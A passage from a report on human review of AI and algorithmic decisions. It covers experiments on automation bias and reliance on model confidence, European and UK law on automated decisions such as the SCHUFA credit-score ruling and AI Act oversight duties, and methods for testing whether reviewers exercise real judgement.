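Showing the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by about 16 points when the model was wrong. The model was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Showing workers only search results and evidence raised accuracy by 8 points when the model was right, with no measurable loss when it was wrong. This was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy.

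One plausible reason is that the model sometimes found the right page and then misread it. Workers who saw only the quotation could notice the mistake, but those who also saw a fluent argument for the wrong verdict were less likely to. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and many workers may have ignored it, which could explain why it didn't help in the same way.

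The choice of which cases to route to reviewers also affects what they should see. Compared with showing the evidence alone, adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised reviewers' accuracy by about 7 points when the model was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If those effects were the same elsewhere, adding the verdict would improve accuracy overall only where the model was right more than about 74% of the time. A process that sends people the least certain cases selects those where the model falls below that level. On the sentences where the model was most confident, it was more accurate than people with any kind of help, so there was little reason to ask people to review them.

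### Did the confidence score cause the over-reliance?

Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance with three displays. Two included the model's confidence. The third showed evidence, reasoning and a verdict without confidence, and adding confidence to it made little difference.

When workers saw only a verdict and its confidence, their accuracy on cases the model got wrong dropped just enough to be significant (p = 0.042). A verdict alone produced no significant drop. But at least one of the displays without a significant drop had almost the same estimated effect (0.34 in log-odds, compared with 0.36 for the verdict with confidence), so we can't conclude from this experiment that adding the score made the drop larger. The score did fail to protect workers from the model's mistakes.

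Every score on these sentences was between 0.50 and 0.62, so workers could see that the model was not much better than a coin toss. They still followed it often enough to do worse on its wrong answers than they would have alone. Gains on its right answers made up for this, so their accuracy across all 280 sentences did not fall. The narrow range of scores may have contributed to the problem. When only low-scoring sentences are routed to reviewers, the scores they see are nearly all alike and give them little help in deciding which verdicts to doubt.

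Results elsewhere are mixed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on answering questions with AI help, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, and the quality of the AI's explanation mattered more. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which seeing confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability but was not enough to improve their decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), however, argues that a confidence score can help people make better decisions if it has good discrimination.

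A model's confidence can also affect how sure reviewers are of themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI's advice was correct made even less difference (5.8 and 5.7). The gaps are small, but they matter if an organisation combines a reviewer's confidence with the model's in a formula, which may then count some of the model's confidence twice.

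### Practice and pay

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence display with 264 workers so they could use majority verdicts. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unassisted workers in the first round. Since people from earlier rounds could take part in the repeat, the two-point gain combines the effects of evidence and practice.

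A final round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Unassisted workers got 74.1% of the uncertain sentences right, up from 67.3%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. With majority verdicts and routing, accuracy on the full set was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. Workers who saw everything, including the model's verdict and confidence, got only 70.0% of the uncertain sentences right, which was worse than workers without help.

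The evidence may have made up for a skill that the workers only learned later, such as knowing what to search for. If so, it would help new reviewers most, and an organisation should check from time to time whether its staff still benefit from it.

Paying for accuracy did not remove the over-reliance. Some workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among workers who had no help from the model, those offered this bonus were more accurate on the sentences the model had got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without the bonus). But workers who were offered the bonus and saw the model's reasoning and verdict were still significantly less accurate on these sentences than unassisted workers offered the same bonus. Lack of effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

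### Anchoring among pathologists

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number seen beforehand. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both in 28 pathology professionals, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with a model's estimate, explanations and detected cells on the screen, but no confidence score.

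One kind of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched from their earlier side of the threshold to the model's. They switched from correct to incorrect 38 times, about 7% of all assisted estimates, and from incorrect to correct 29 times.

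Yet the estimates themselves became more accurate. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. To see how both results can be true, consider how participants combined the two numbers. Their final estimates were roughly

0.55 × (own earlier estimate) + 0.44 × (model's estimate),

leaving out a constant. Suppose an image has 24% tumour cells, a pathologist first estimates 14%, and the model estimates 40%. The combined estimate is 25.3%. The error has fallen from 10 points to about 1, but the pathologist is now on the wrong side of the line. A review process that ends in a yes-or-no decision should therefore measure decisions, since a smaller average error may hide new mistakes.

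A weight of 0.44 is close to a simple average, which is sensible when two estimates are equally good and independent. But participants also moved towards the model's poor estimates, although less strongly. Under time pressure, the model's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Participants didn't switch from right to wrong more often, but when they did, the estimates were further from the truth. More experienced participants relied on the model less.

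The 7% figure is probably not all automation bias. Everyone worked alone first and then with the model, and no group repeated the task alone. Some participants might have crossed the 25% line on a second attempt without any advice.

### Rejecting a lie detector

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite problem. They asked 373 people to judge whether short statements about events such as car accidents were true. Participants saw a fictitious AI lie detector's scores, which ranged from −50 (a confident "lie") to 50 (a confident "true"), and answered on the same scale. The detector was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other.

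The more confident the detector was, the further participants' answers were from its score, especially when it classified someone as lying. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people are averse to confident accusations. They suggest that participants overestimated their own ability to spot lies and were reluctant to accuse anyone falsely.

But the distance between people's answers and the detector's score can grow with the detector's confidence even if people trust confident and unconfident scores equally. Suppose someone always halves the score and then adds 7 points to give the speaker the benefit of the doubt. For a score of −10, they answer 2, which is 12 points away. For a score of −45, they answer −15.5, which is 29.5 points away. The distance more than doubles, although they give the detector a weight of one half in both cases. Only the confident accusation leads them to answer "lie".

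The detector's scores averaged about −25 for accusations and 25 for statements it called true, while participants' answers averaged about −5 and 19. These averages fit well with participants giving the detector's score about half weight and leaning about 7 points towards believing the speaker. The study therefore doesn't establish that high confidence itself put people off.

It does show that participants made poor use of an accurate model. When they used the better detector, their answers separated truth from lies with an AUROC of 0.76, while the detector alone scored 0.90. The averages imply that participants gave this detector a weight of about 0.6 and the one that was barely better than chance about 0.4. They noticed the difference in accuracy but did not adjust the weights nearly enough. They had no financial reason to be accurate, and their judgements had no consequences for the speakers.

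The pathologists and the participants in the lie-detection study gave the machine a similar weight, although one study describes over-reliance and the other unjustified rejection. Giving the machine about half the weight is too much when it is no better than chance and too little when it is much more accurate than the person. Reviewers have to know which situation applies, and they can't learn their own accuracy from a confidence score for a single case.

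### When do people and AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

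When people were more accurate than the AI, people and the AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with AI. The AI was also right 73% of the time when identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

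People and AI did not perform significantly better or worse together in experiments that showed the AI's confidence than in experiments that didn't. This comparison is limited because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and models. It also averages across good and bad confidence scores, so it can't rule out a benefit from good ones. The results varied widely, and all of the experiments predate today's models. Choosing the better performer, human or AI, after seeing the results also slightly favours that performer, because luck partly determines which one does better.

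In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Routing also divides the work, and in the fact-checking study it gave people the sentences on which they were more accurate than the model. Vaccaro and colleagues would expect a combination to work in such cases. Without routing, workers did not match the model even with help.

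### Asking for an independent answer first

An organisation can ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the model's. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance. The organisation can also combine the reviewer's first answer with the model's probability in a formula, as the previous section described. Comparing reviewers' first and final answers shows how often the model's output corrects them and how often it misleads them.

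People risk becoming attached to their first answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and asked them to choose the missing panel. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation.

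Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they could probably have done much better by following it. Each additional point of participants' initial confidence, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds that they would accept a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%. Relying on their own confidence would be reasonable if confident people were usually right, but most first answers here were wrong. The explanation made participants more confident without making them more accurate.

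A model's explanation can still persuade people who have already given their own answer. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to label news articles as left, centre or right, then showed them GPT-4's label and an explanation. The odds of switching were about three times higher with a detailed explanation than with a brief one. A switch was not necessarily a mistake, since political slant is partly a matter of opinion. Participants also became more confident whether or not GPT-4's label matched the reference label for the publisher.

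Asking reviewers for their own answer first therefore works best when they are at least about as accurate as the model. It takes the time of a full unaided review plus a second look. To save time, the process can show the model's answer only when it differs from the reviewer's, but errors they share will then go unnoticed.

### Probabilities or explanations

Cohen and colleagues also compared displays without asking for a first answer. They chose questions so that the AI was right exactly 60% of the time, and assigned 20 people to each display.

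| | Visual puzzles: accuracy | Visual puzzles: AI errors corrected | Logic questions: accuracy | Logic questions: AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer with probabilities | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| AI's answer with its explanation | between 53.5% and 60.5% | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| AI's answer only | between 53.5% and 60.5% | not stated | 48.5% | 27.5% |

People without AI answered 24.6% of the puzzles correctly. All of the displays improved accuracy a great deal, but the differences between them were not significant. On the logic questions, taken from the US law school admission test, explanations clearly worked best. People who saw them were more accurate than the AI, while people who saw probabilities would have been more accurate if they had accepted every AI answer.

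This seems to contradict the fact-checking study, where reasoning and verdicts misled people. The type of task may explain the difference. A reader can find the faulty step in an argument about a logic question because everything needed to check it is on the page. Checking a claim about the outside world requires another source, and a false claim may sound as convincing as a true one. The studies also used different AI models. With 20 people per display, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

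In the puzzle study, people who saw the AI's probabilities had an accuracy of 60.5%. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had replaced the person's whenever the gap between the AI's two highest probabilities was large enough. They calculated this after the experiment, so the rule still needs a test on new puzzles, but the result suggests that people left much of the information in the probabilities unused.

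### What to show, and what it costs

A display that doubles review time halves the number of cases people can review. In the fact-checking study, unassisted workers in the first round completed about 25 ratings an hour. Workers with evidence later completed about 15, partly because they rated only the harder sentences. But every display also slowed workers down compared with unassisted workers in the same round.

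| Design | Evidence on accuracy | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Hide both verdict and confidence | Avoids over-reliance, and worked as well as any display for practised fact-checkers | The time of an unaided review |
| Show the verdict but hide its confidence | No significant harm from a verdict alone, but over-reliance when reasoning was added | Longer than an unaided review in the fact-checking study |
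| Show confidence as a number | No significant gain over the answer alone on puzzles or logic questions | Tended to add time in the fact-checking study |
| Show confidence in words | Little direct evidence | Unknown |
| Show it after a first answer | Can reduce over-reliance, but people may keep wrong first answers | A full unaided review plus a second look |
| Show evidence only | A gain of 6 points for less practised fact-checkers, and none for practised ones | Up to 1.7 minutes more per rating |

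There is too little evidence to say whether a model's confidence should be shown in words or numbers. Jain and colleagues always showed both together, so their experiment can't separate their effects. They cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues as a sign that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." may work better than percentages. However, "fairly confident" may mean 60% to one reviewer and 85% to another, so a process that uses words should define the range each phrase covers.

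When a model passes uncertain cases to people, hiding both its verdict and its confidence is a sensible default. New reviewers can also see the evidence if the organisation can spare the extra time. Explanations are worth testing where reviewers can check every step on the page, as with the logic questions.

If the model is more accurate than its reviewers on the cases they receive, showing them its verdict will usually make them more accurate than they were alone, but still less accurate than the model. A different display is unlikely to fix this, so the organisation has to give reviewers information or time that the model didn't have, or send them different cases.

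## When does a score meant as advice become the decision?

A score has become the decision when other evidence rarely changes the outcome based on the score, even if a person signs each result. European courts have examined this mainly in disputes about credit scores. EU and UK lawmakers have set rules for the people who review automated decisions, but organisations must work out for themselves how to tell real review from a formality.

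### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe and passes these scores to banks and other firms. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether calculating such a score could itself be an automated decision.

The dispute began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score, 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data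 protection authority rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU judges.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies when automated processing alone produces a decision that has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a bank that receives too low a score refuses the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

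They also wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the score from SCHUFA. The bank could not have given her one either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. The judges left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, which that court seriously doubted. Without a valid legal basis, SCHUFA would be violating Article 22's prohibition on automated decisions. The judges also didn't specify what percentage of refusals would mean that a lender draws strongly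 on a score.

### What the ruling means for confidence scores

SCHUFA's score estimates how a person will behave, while a model's confidence estimates whether the model's output is correct, but confidence can also determine a decision. Suppose a model labels applications for housing benefit as eligible or ineligible, and staff refuse almost every application that it labels ineligible with confidence above 0.95. The label and its confidence then determine the result much as SCHUFA's score did, so Article 22 probably applies. It wouldn't apply to a model that reads the amounts on companies' invoices, because no individual is significantly affected. It probably also doesn't apply when confidence only determines which applications get a second reader, as long as the first reader makes a real decision.

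The argument about a gap in protection is strongest when one organisation produces the score and another uses it, as when a software company supplies fraud scores to insurers. If the insurer runs its own model, it can explain both the score and the decision, and the main issue is whether its staff contribute enough for the decision not to be "solely" automated. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle that, because it gives no test for how much a person has to do. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that a bank employee made the final decision about OQ's loan, but the judgment doesn't mention an employee.

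Companies had assumed that Article 22 would not apply if a person took the last step, but Noguera points out that a company supplying the score can no longer rely on this. She expects the ruling to affect health, insurance, housing and employment as well. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, also sees issues of transparency and accountability well beyond credit.

The ruling also creates a difficulty for suppliers. As Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog, the same score could be a decision when one bank relies on it alone and information when another bank weighs it with other factors. The supplier has to inform people before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know how its customers will use the score. A company that sells model outputs with confidence scores could have the same problem. It can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing with customers on how they may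 use the scores and checking that they keep to the agreement.

### Proving that a score made the difference

Later cases have mostly been about evidence. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would make it possible to understand and challenge the decision. But this right applies only to automated decisions, so courts have had to determine how much a score influenced a particular refusal.

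Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), requires proof of a specific decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and its system could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if a score was too low. A lower court thought this was enough because the score was a decisive factor in how such companies treated customers. The higher court overturned that ruling because nobody had established that the company had made a decision about this man, or how it had affected him.

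German courts have disagreed about when a score counts as an automated decision. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court presumed that a firm that pays for a score is strongly influenced by it, unless the credit agency shows otherwise. Two months later, in OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), a higher court took the narrower view that there is no automated decision where the score is one criterion among several and the recipient has real room to depart from it.

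A bank's staff may be free to approve applicants with low scores and still refuse nearly all of them. The finding in SCHUFA was about what banks did with low scores, so a staff handbook that permits exceptions is weak evidence that the score is only advice.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled that people who want an explanation of their SCHUFA score must show that it largely determined a decision about a contract, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*. If a refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score, the court will presume that the score largely determined the refusal. SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*. The BGH sent the four cases back to a court in Dresden, which had not established whether the scores had influenced any contracts.

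*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) objects that people can find out how the score is calculated only after it has harmed them. A few weeks before the ruling, Janal had argued in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (2026) that German civil courts were largely carrying on as they had before the EU judgments. From 20 November 2026, a new German law removes part of the problem by obliging SCHUFA to explain its calculations whether or not the score has had negative consequences (Reuters, *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht*, 2026).

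A score's influence is easier to establish when no person takes part in the decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026 for automatically deactivating the accounts of drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud. Uber has appealed (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). It says people are now involved in these decisions (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). Whether they make a difference depends on what they can see and do, and on how often they reverse a deactivation.

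### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Article 14 obliges companies that develop high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. The people who oversee a system have to be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
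- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

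These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

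The provision on automation bias is the weakest part of Article 14, because being aware of a bias may not reduce it. Jain and colleagues warned workers in their fact-checking study that the model could be wrong, but the workers still followed it on many of its mistakes. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how often reviewers catch errors, so an organisation could train its staff, give them a button to reverse the output, and never learn that staff don't use it when they should.

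Organisations also have a lot of freedom in deciding what reaches a reviewer. Louise Yorke shows this in *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of public services (not the paper of the same name in the previous section). She had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and output format. Accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3% across the versions. But when she applied the same rule to each, sending answers that scored below 0.99 to a person, the share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. One likely reason is that, in some versions, her program may have read the score before the model reached its final answer. An organisation could make the same mistake and still report that people review all uncertain cases.

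Yorke also analysed 37 UK and EU documents that set requirements for AI in public services. The documents call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to the organisations involved.

### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

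The UK test is therefore what the person contributed, while the test in SCHUFA was how heavily the recipient relied on the score. The two tests will often give the same result. If a bank employee refuses every applicant below a certain score without opening the file, the bank draws strongly on the score and the employee's involvement is hardly meaningful. The results could differ if the employee reads each file carefully but has good reasons to follow the score almost every time. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account, but it doesn't bind them because it was decided after the UK left the EU.

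The EU and UK differ more in the legal consequences than in the tests. In the EU, an automated decision with significant effects is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, organisations can now generally make such decisions if they inform people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. UK organisations therefore have less reason than before to add a token reviewer to avoid the rules.

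The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't qualify. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it against all the available information instead of applying it routinely. The office wrote that guidance under the earlier law, so organisations should check whether a newer version has replaced it.

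### Do reviewers have the abilities the rules assume?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by automation, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on people recognising when an algorithm is wrong, and concludes from the research that people mostly can't do this reliably.

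Green also thinks policies requiring human oversight can do harm. A government agency may find it easier to introduce a poor algorithm if it can promise that an official will check each result. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that official, who had little chance of noticing the problem, rather than on the agency that chose the algorithm or the company that sold it. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification before the agency starts using it.

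The most convincing reply is that people fail as reviewers under particular conditions, many of which an organisation can change. In the fact-checking study, workers who saw the model's reasoning and verdict did worse on the cases it got wrong, but those who saw only the evidence did not. In the German screening study PRAIM, radiologists changed their assessment after some safety-net warnings but not others. Reviewers may also learn things the model was never given, such as a benefit claimant's explanation that a large payment into her account was a loan from her sister.

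This reply is a good argument against abandoning human review, but it doesn't answer Green's objection to assuming that review works. If the success of review depends on the conditions, an organisation has to create those conditions and then check the results. For government decisions about benefits or policing, it seems reasonable to require evidence that review works before the system is in general use, because the people affected usually can't take their case to another agency.

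### Conditions for a score to remain advice

The court rulings, the oversight rules and the experiments on reviewers suggest six conditions.

| Condition | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| The reviewer has other evidence | The screen shows only the score and the recommended outcome |
| The reviewer has time to use it | The daily target leaves 72 seconds for a file that takes six minutes to read |
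| The reviewer is competent | The reviewer can't name a situation in which the score would be misleading |
| The reviewer has authority | Only a manager can reverse the recommendation |
| Departing costs no more than agreeing | Agreeing takes one click, while departing requires a report |
| Outcomes change when other evidence points the other way | Files with strong contrary evidence nearly always end as the score recommended |

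Time is the easiest condition to check. The 72 seconds in the table is the time a reviewer has for each file when handling 400 in an eight-hour day. If reading a file takes six minutes, one reviewer can read 80 a day, so the organisation needs five reviewers or has to send fewer files for review.

A score can become the decision when rejecting it takes more effort than accepting it, which is easy to overlook. Suppose reviewers have a target of ten files an hour, and rejecting a recommendation means filling in a form for ten minutes. Each rejection then uses up the time for almost two other files, so a reviewer with moderate doubts has a good reason to agree. Reviewers may also agree to avoid scrutiny if supervisors examine only the cases in which they departed from the score, and nobody will then notice when they wrongly agree. Organisations have good reasons to ask reviewers to explain departures,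 since this discourages arbitrary decisions and may reveal faults in the model. But they can ask for an equally short explanation when a reviewer agrees, and supervisors can check both kinds of case.

The last condition matters most because a process may meet all the others and still fail it. Even reviewers with plenty of time, training and authority may follow the score out of habit.

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee more accurate decisions. If reviewers are much less accurate than the model and have no useful extra information, an organisation may do better to let the model decide where the law allows it, and provide a proper human review for people who contest the result. This is more honest than having staff sign thousands of results they can't improve. If the law requires a person's judgement, the organisation should give reviewers better information or choose a different process.

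### Why agreement rates cannot settle the matter

The rate at which reviewers agree with a model can't show that the model is good or that people still exercise judgement, though organisations often cite it as evidence of one or the other. Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing 1,000 applications and is right about 950 of them. The table shows four possible reviewers. The checker, from the section on thresholds, corrects 80% of the model's errors and overturns 1% of its right answers.

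| Reviewer | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong | Overall agreement | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the right answer | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0 |
| Checks each file, with some mistakes | 99% | 20% | 95% | about 20 |
| Rejects one in 20 at random without reading | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 |

The first three reviewers have the same overall agreement of 95%. The one who rejects at random overturns about 48 right recommendations and leaves about 48 wrong ones in place, which is worse than having no reviewer. Someone might do this because staff are expected to override the model now and then. A target for the override rate would encourage random rejections.

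These reviewers differ clearly in how often they agree with the 50 wrong recommendations: 0%, 20%, 95% and 100%. To measure this, an organisation has to find out which recommendations were wrong without relying on the reviewer being tested. It can use past cases whose outcomes are known, or have experienced staff decide a random sample without seeing the score. Asking other versions of the same model is not enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yorke's study of prime minister's questions, all eight versions agreed with each other but not with the human coders on the topic of 191 questions. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, but comparing the versions only with each other would have missed the real errors among these answers.

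The number of wrong recommendations limits how precise the result is. If a reviewer accepts 10 of 50 wrong recommendations, the estimated acceptance rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 33%. That is precise enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who hardly reads, but not to compare two fairly careful reviewers.

When a reviewer agrees with a model's wrong recommendation, that doesn't show that the score caused the mistake. A forged payslip could fool both the model and a reviewer who never saw its output. To separate the score's influence from the difficulty of the case, an organisation has to compare what reviewers decide with and without the score.

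### Hiding or varying the score

The simplest way to measure a score's influence on reviewers is to hide it in randomly chosen cases. Suppose a model recommends refusing 400 applications, and reviewers see the score and recommendation for a random half of them. They refuse 164 of the 200 applications where they see the recommendation (82%) and 116 of the 200 where they don't (58%). The difference is 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15 to 33. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, so the displayed recommendation is the likely cause. The organisation should do the same calculation separately for applications the model recommends approving. If it combined them with the recommended refusals, extra approvals and extra refusals could cancel out.

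Hiding the score works only if reviewers can't guess it. If they know that the system sends them only applications it scores as risky, they still know roughly what each score is. Adding some randomly chosen applications to their queue makes the guess less reliable.

A difference of 24 points doesn't prove over-reliance, since good advice ought to change some decisions. The more important question is whether other evidence still matters once reviewers have seen the score. An organisation can test this with invented files that combine a favourable or unfavourable score with favourable or unfavourable documents. Each reviewer gets a random selection. The refusal rates might look like this:

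| Score and documents | Refusals if the score is advice | Refusals if the score decides |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable score, favourable documents | 4% | 4% |
| Favourable score, unfavourable documents | 60% | 8% |
| Unfavourable score, favourable documents | 30% | 92% |
| Unfavourable score, unfavourable documents | 96% | 96% |

In the process where the score is advice, changing the documents moves the refusal rate by 56 or 66 points, and changing the score moves it by 26 or 36 points. In the other process, changing the documents moves it by 4 points and changing the score moves it by 88. The two processes look identical on files where the score and the documents agree, which are usually the great majority, so an organisation that looks only at ordinary cases could miss the difference.

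The result depends on how strong the contrary evidence is. If the documents in the invented files are only slightly unfavourable, a reviewer may be right to follow the score. Experienced staff should first judge the documents without the score, so that the organisation knows which decision the documents support.

In a test on live cases, hiding the score is ethically acceptable if an unaided review would be an acceptable way to decide the case. That is probably true for invoices, because a mistaken payment can usually be recovered. For mammograms, hiding a suspicion score might lead radiologists to miss a cancer they would otherwise have found. A safer test there is to record the radiologist's decision first, then show the score and allow a change. This measures how often the score changes a decision while still showing it to every reviewer, although reviewers may be less willing to change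 a first answer than they would be in their normal work.

Showing a reviewer a false score about a real person is much harder to justify, because it could cause a wrongful refusal. It may also conflict with the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Altered scores belong in invented files or closed cases where the result can't affect anyone. Organisations should tell reviewers that their work will include some test files, without saying which, and should not punish individuals for their results. Otherwise reviewers may learn to spot the tests instead of reading the files.

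Sometimes ordinary records can replace an experiment. Suppose the software marks applications scoring 0.70 or higher as "high risk". Applications at 0.69 and 0.71 should be nearly alike, so if reviewers refuse 35% of those just below the cutoff and 75% of those just above it, the label probably explains most of the jump. The comparison needs many cases close to the cutoff, and it measures the label's influence only there. It also fails if something else changes at 0.70, such as which team handles the applications.

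## How should a review process that uses confidence be tested?

An organisation should first test a review process on past cases, where mistakes harm nobody, and let the model close real cases only after it has passed several further tests. Testing must continue after that, because models, cases and reviewers change, and because reviewers who see only uncertain cases never find the errors the model made with high confidence.

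| Stage | What happens | A problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled local cases | Staff compare the model's confidence with known answers | Confidence is too high for one type of case |
| Threshold test | Staff choose a threshold on some cases and test it on others | The threshold worked only by luck |
| Unseen run | The model scores live cases, but nobody uses its output | Current cases differ from past ones |
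| Comparison | People alone, the model alone and routing handle similar cases | Reviewers do no better than the model |
| Live use | People audit confident cases, and planted errors test reviewers | An update or a heavier workload causes more errors |

### Labelled cases from the organisation's own work

The first stage needs a random sample of the organisation's own cases, answered by people who haven't seen the model's output. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes an audit of this kind. An automated system had classified 19,405 publications, and a reviewer checked 1,000 of them without seeing the system's labels or reasons. Because of the results, the researchers cut one of their main counts by more than half.

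Staff should measure calibration and discrimination separately for each type of task, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the model's confidence was 22 percentage points too high when it chose among eleven or more options, but 5 points too low when it chose among three to five. Correcting each type of task separately moved two of five example mistakes across a confidence threshold of 0.9.

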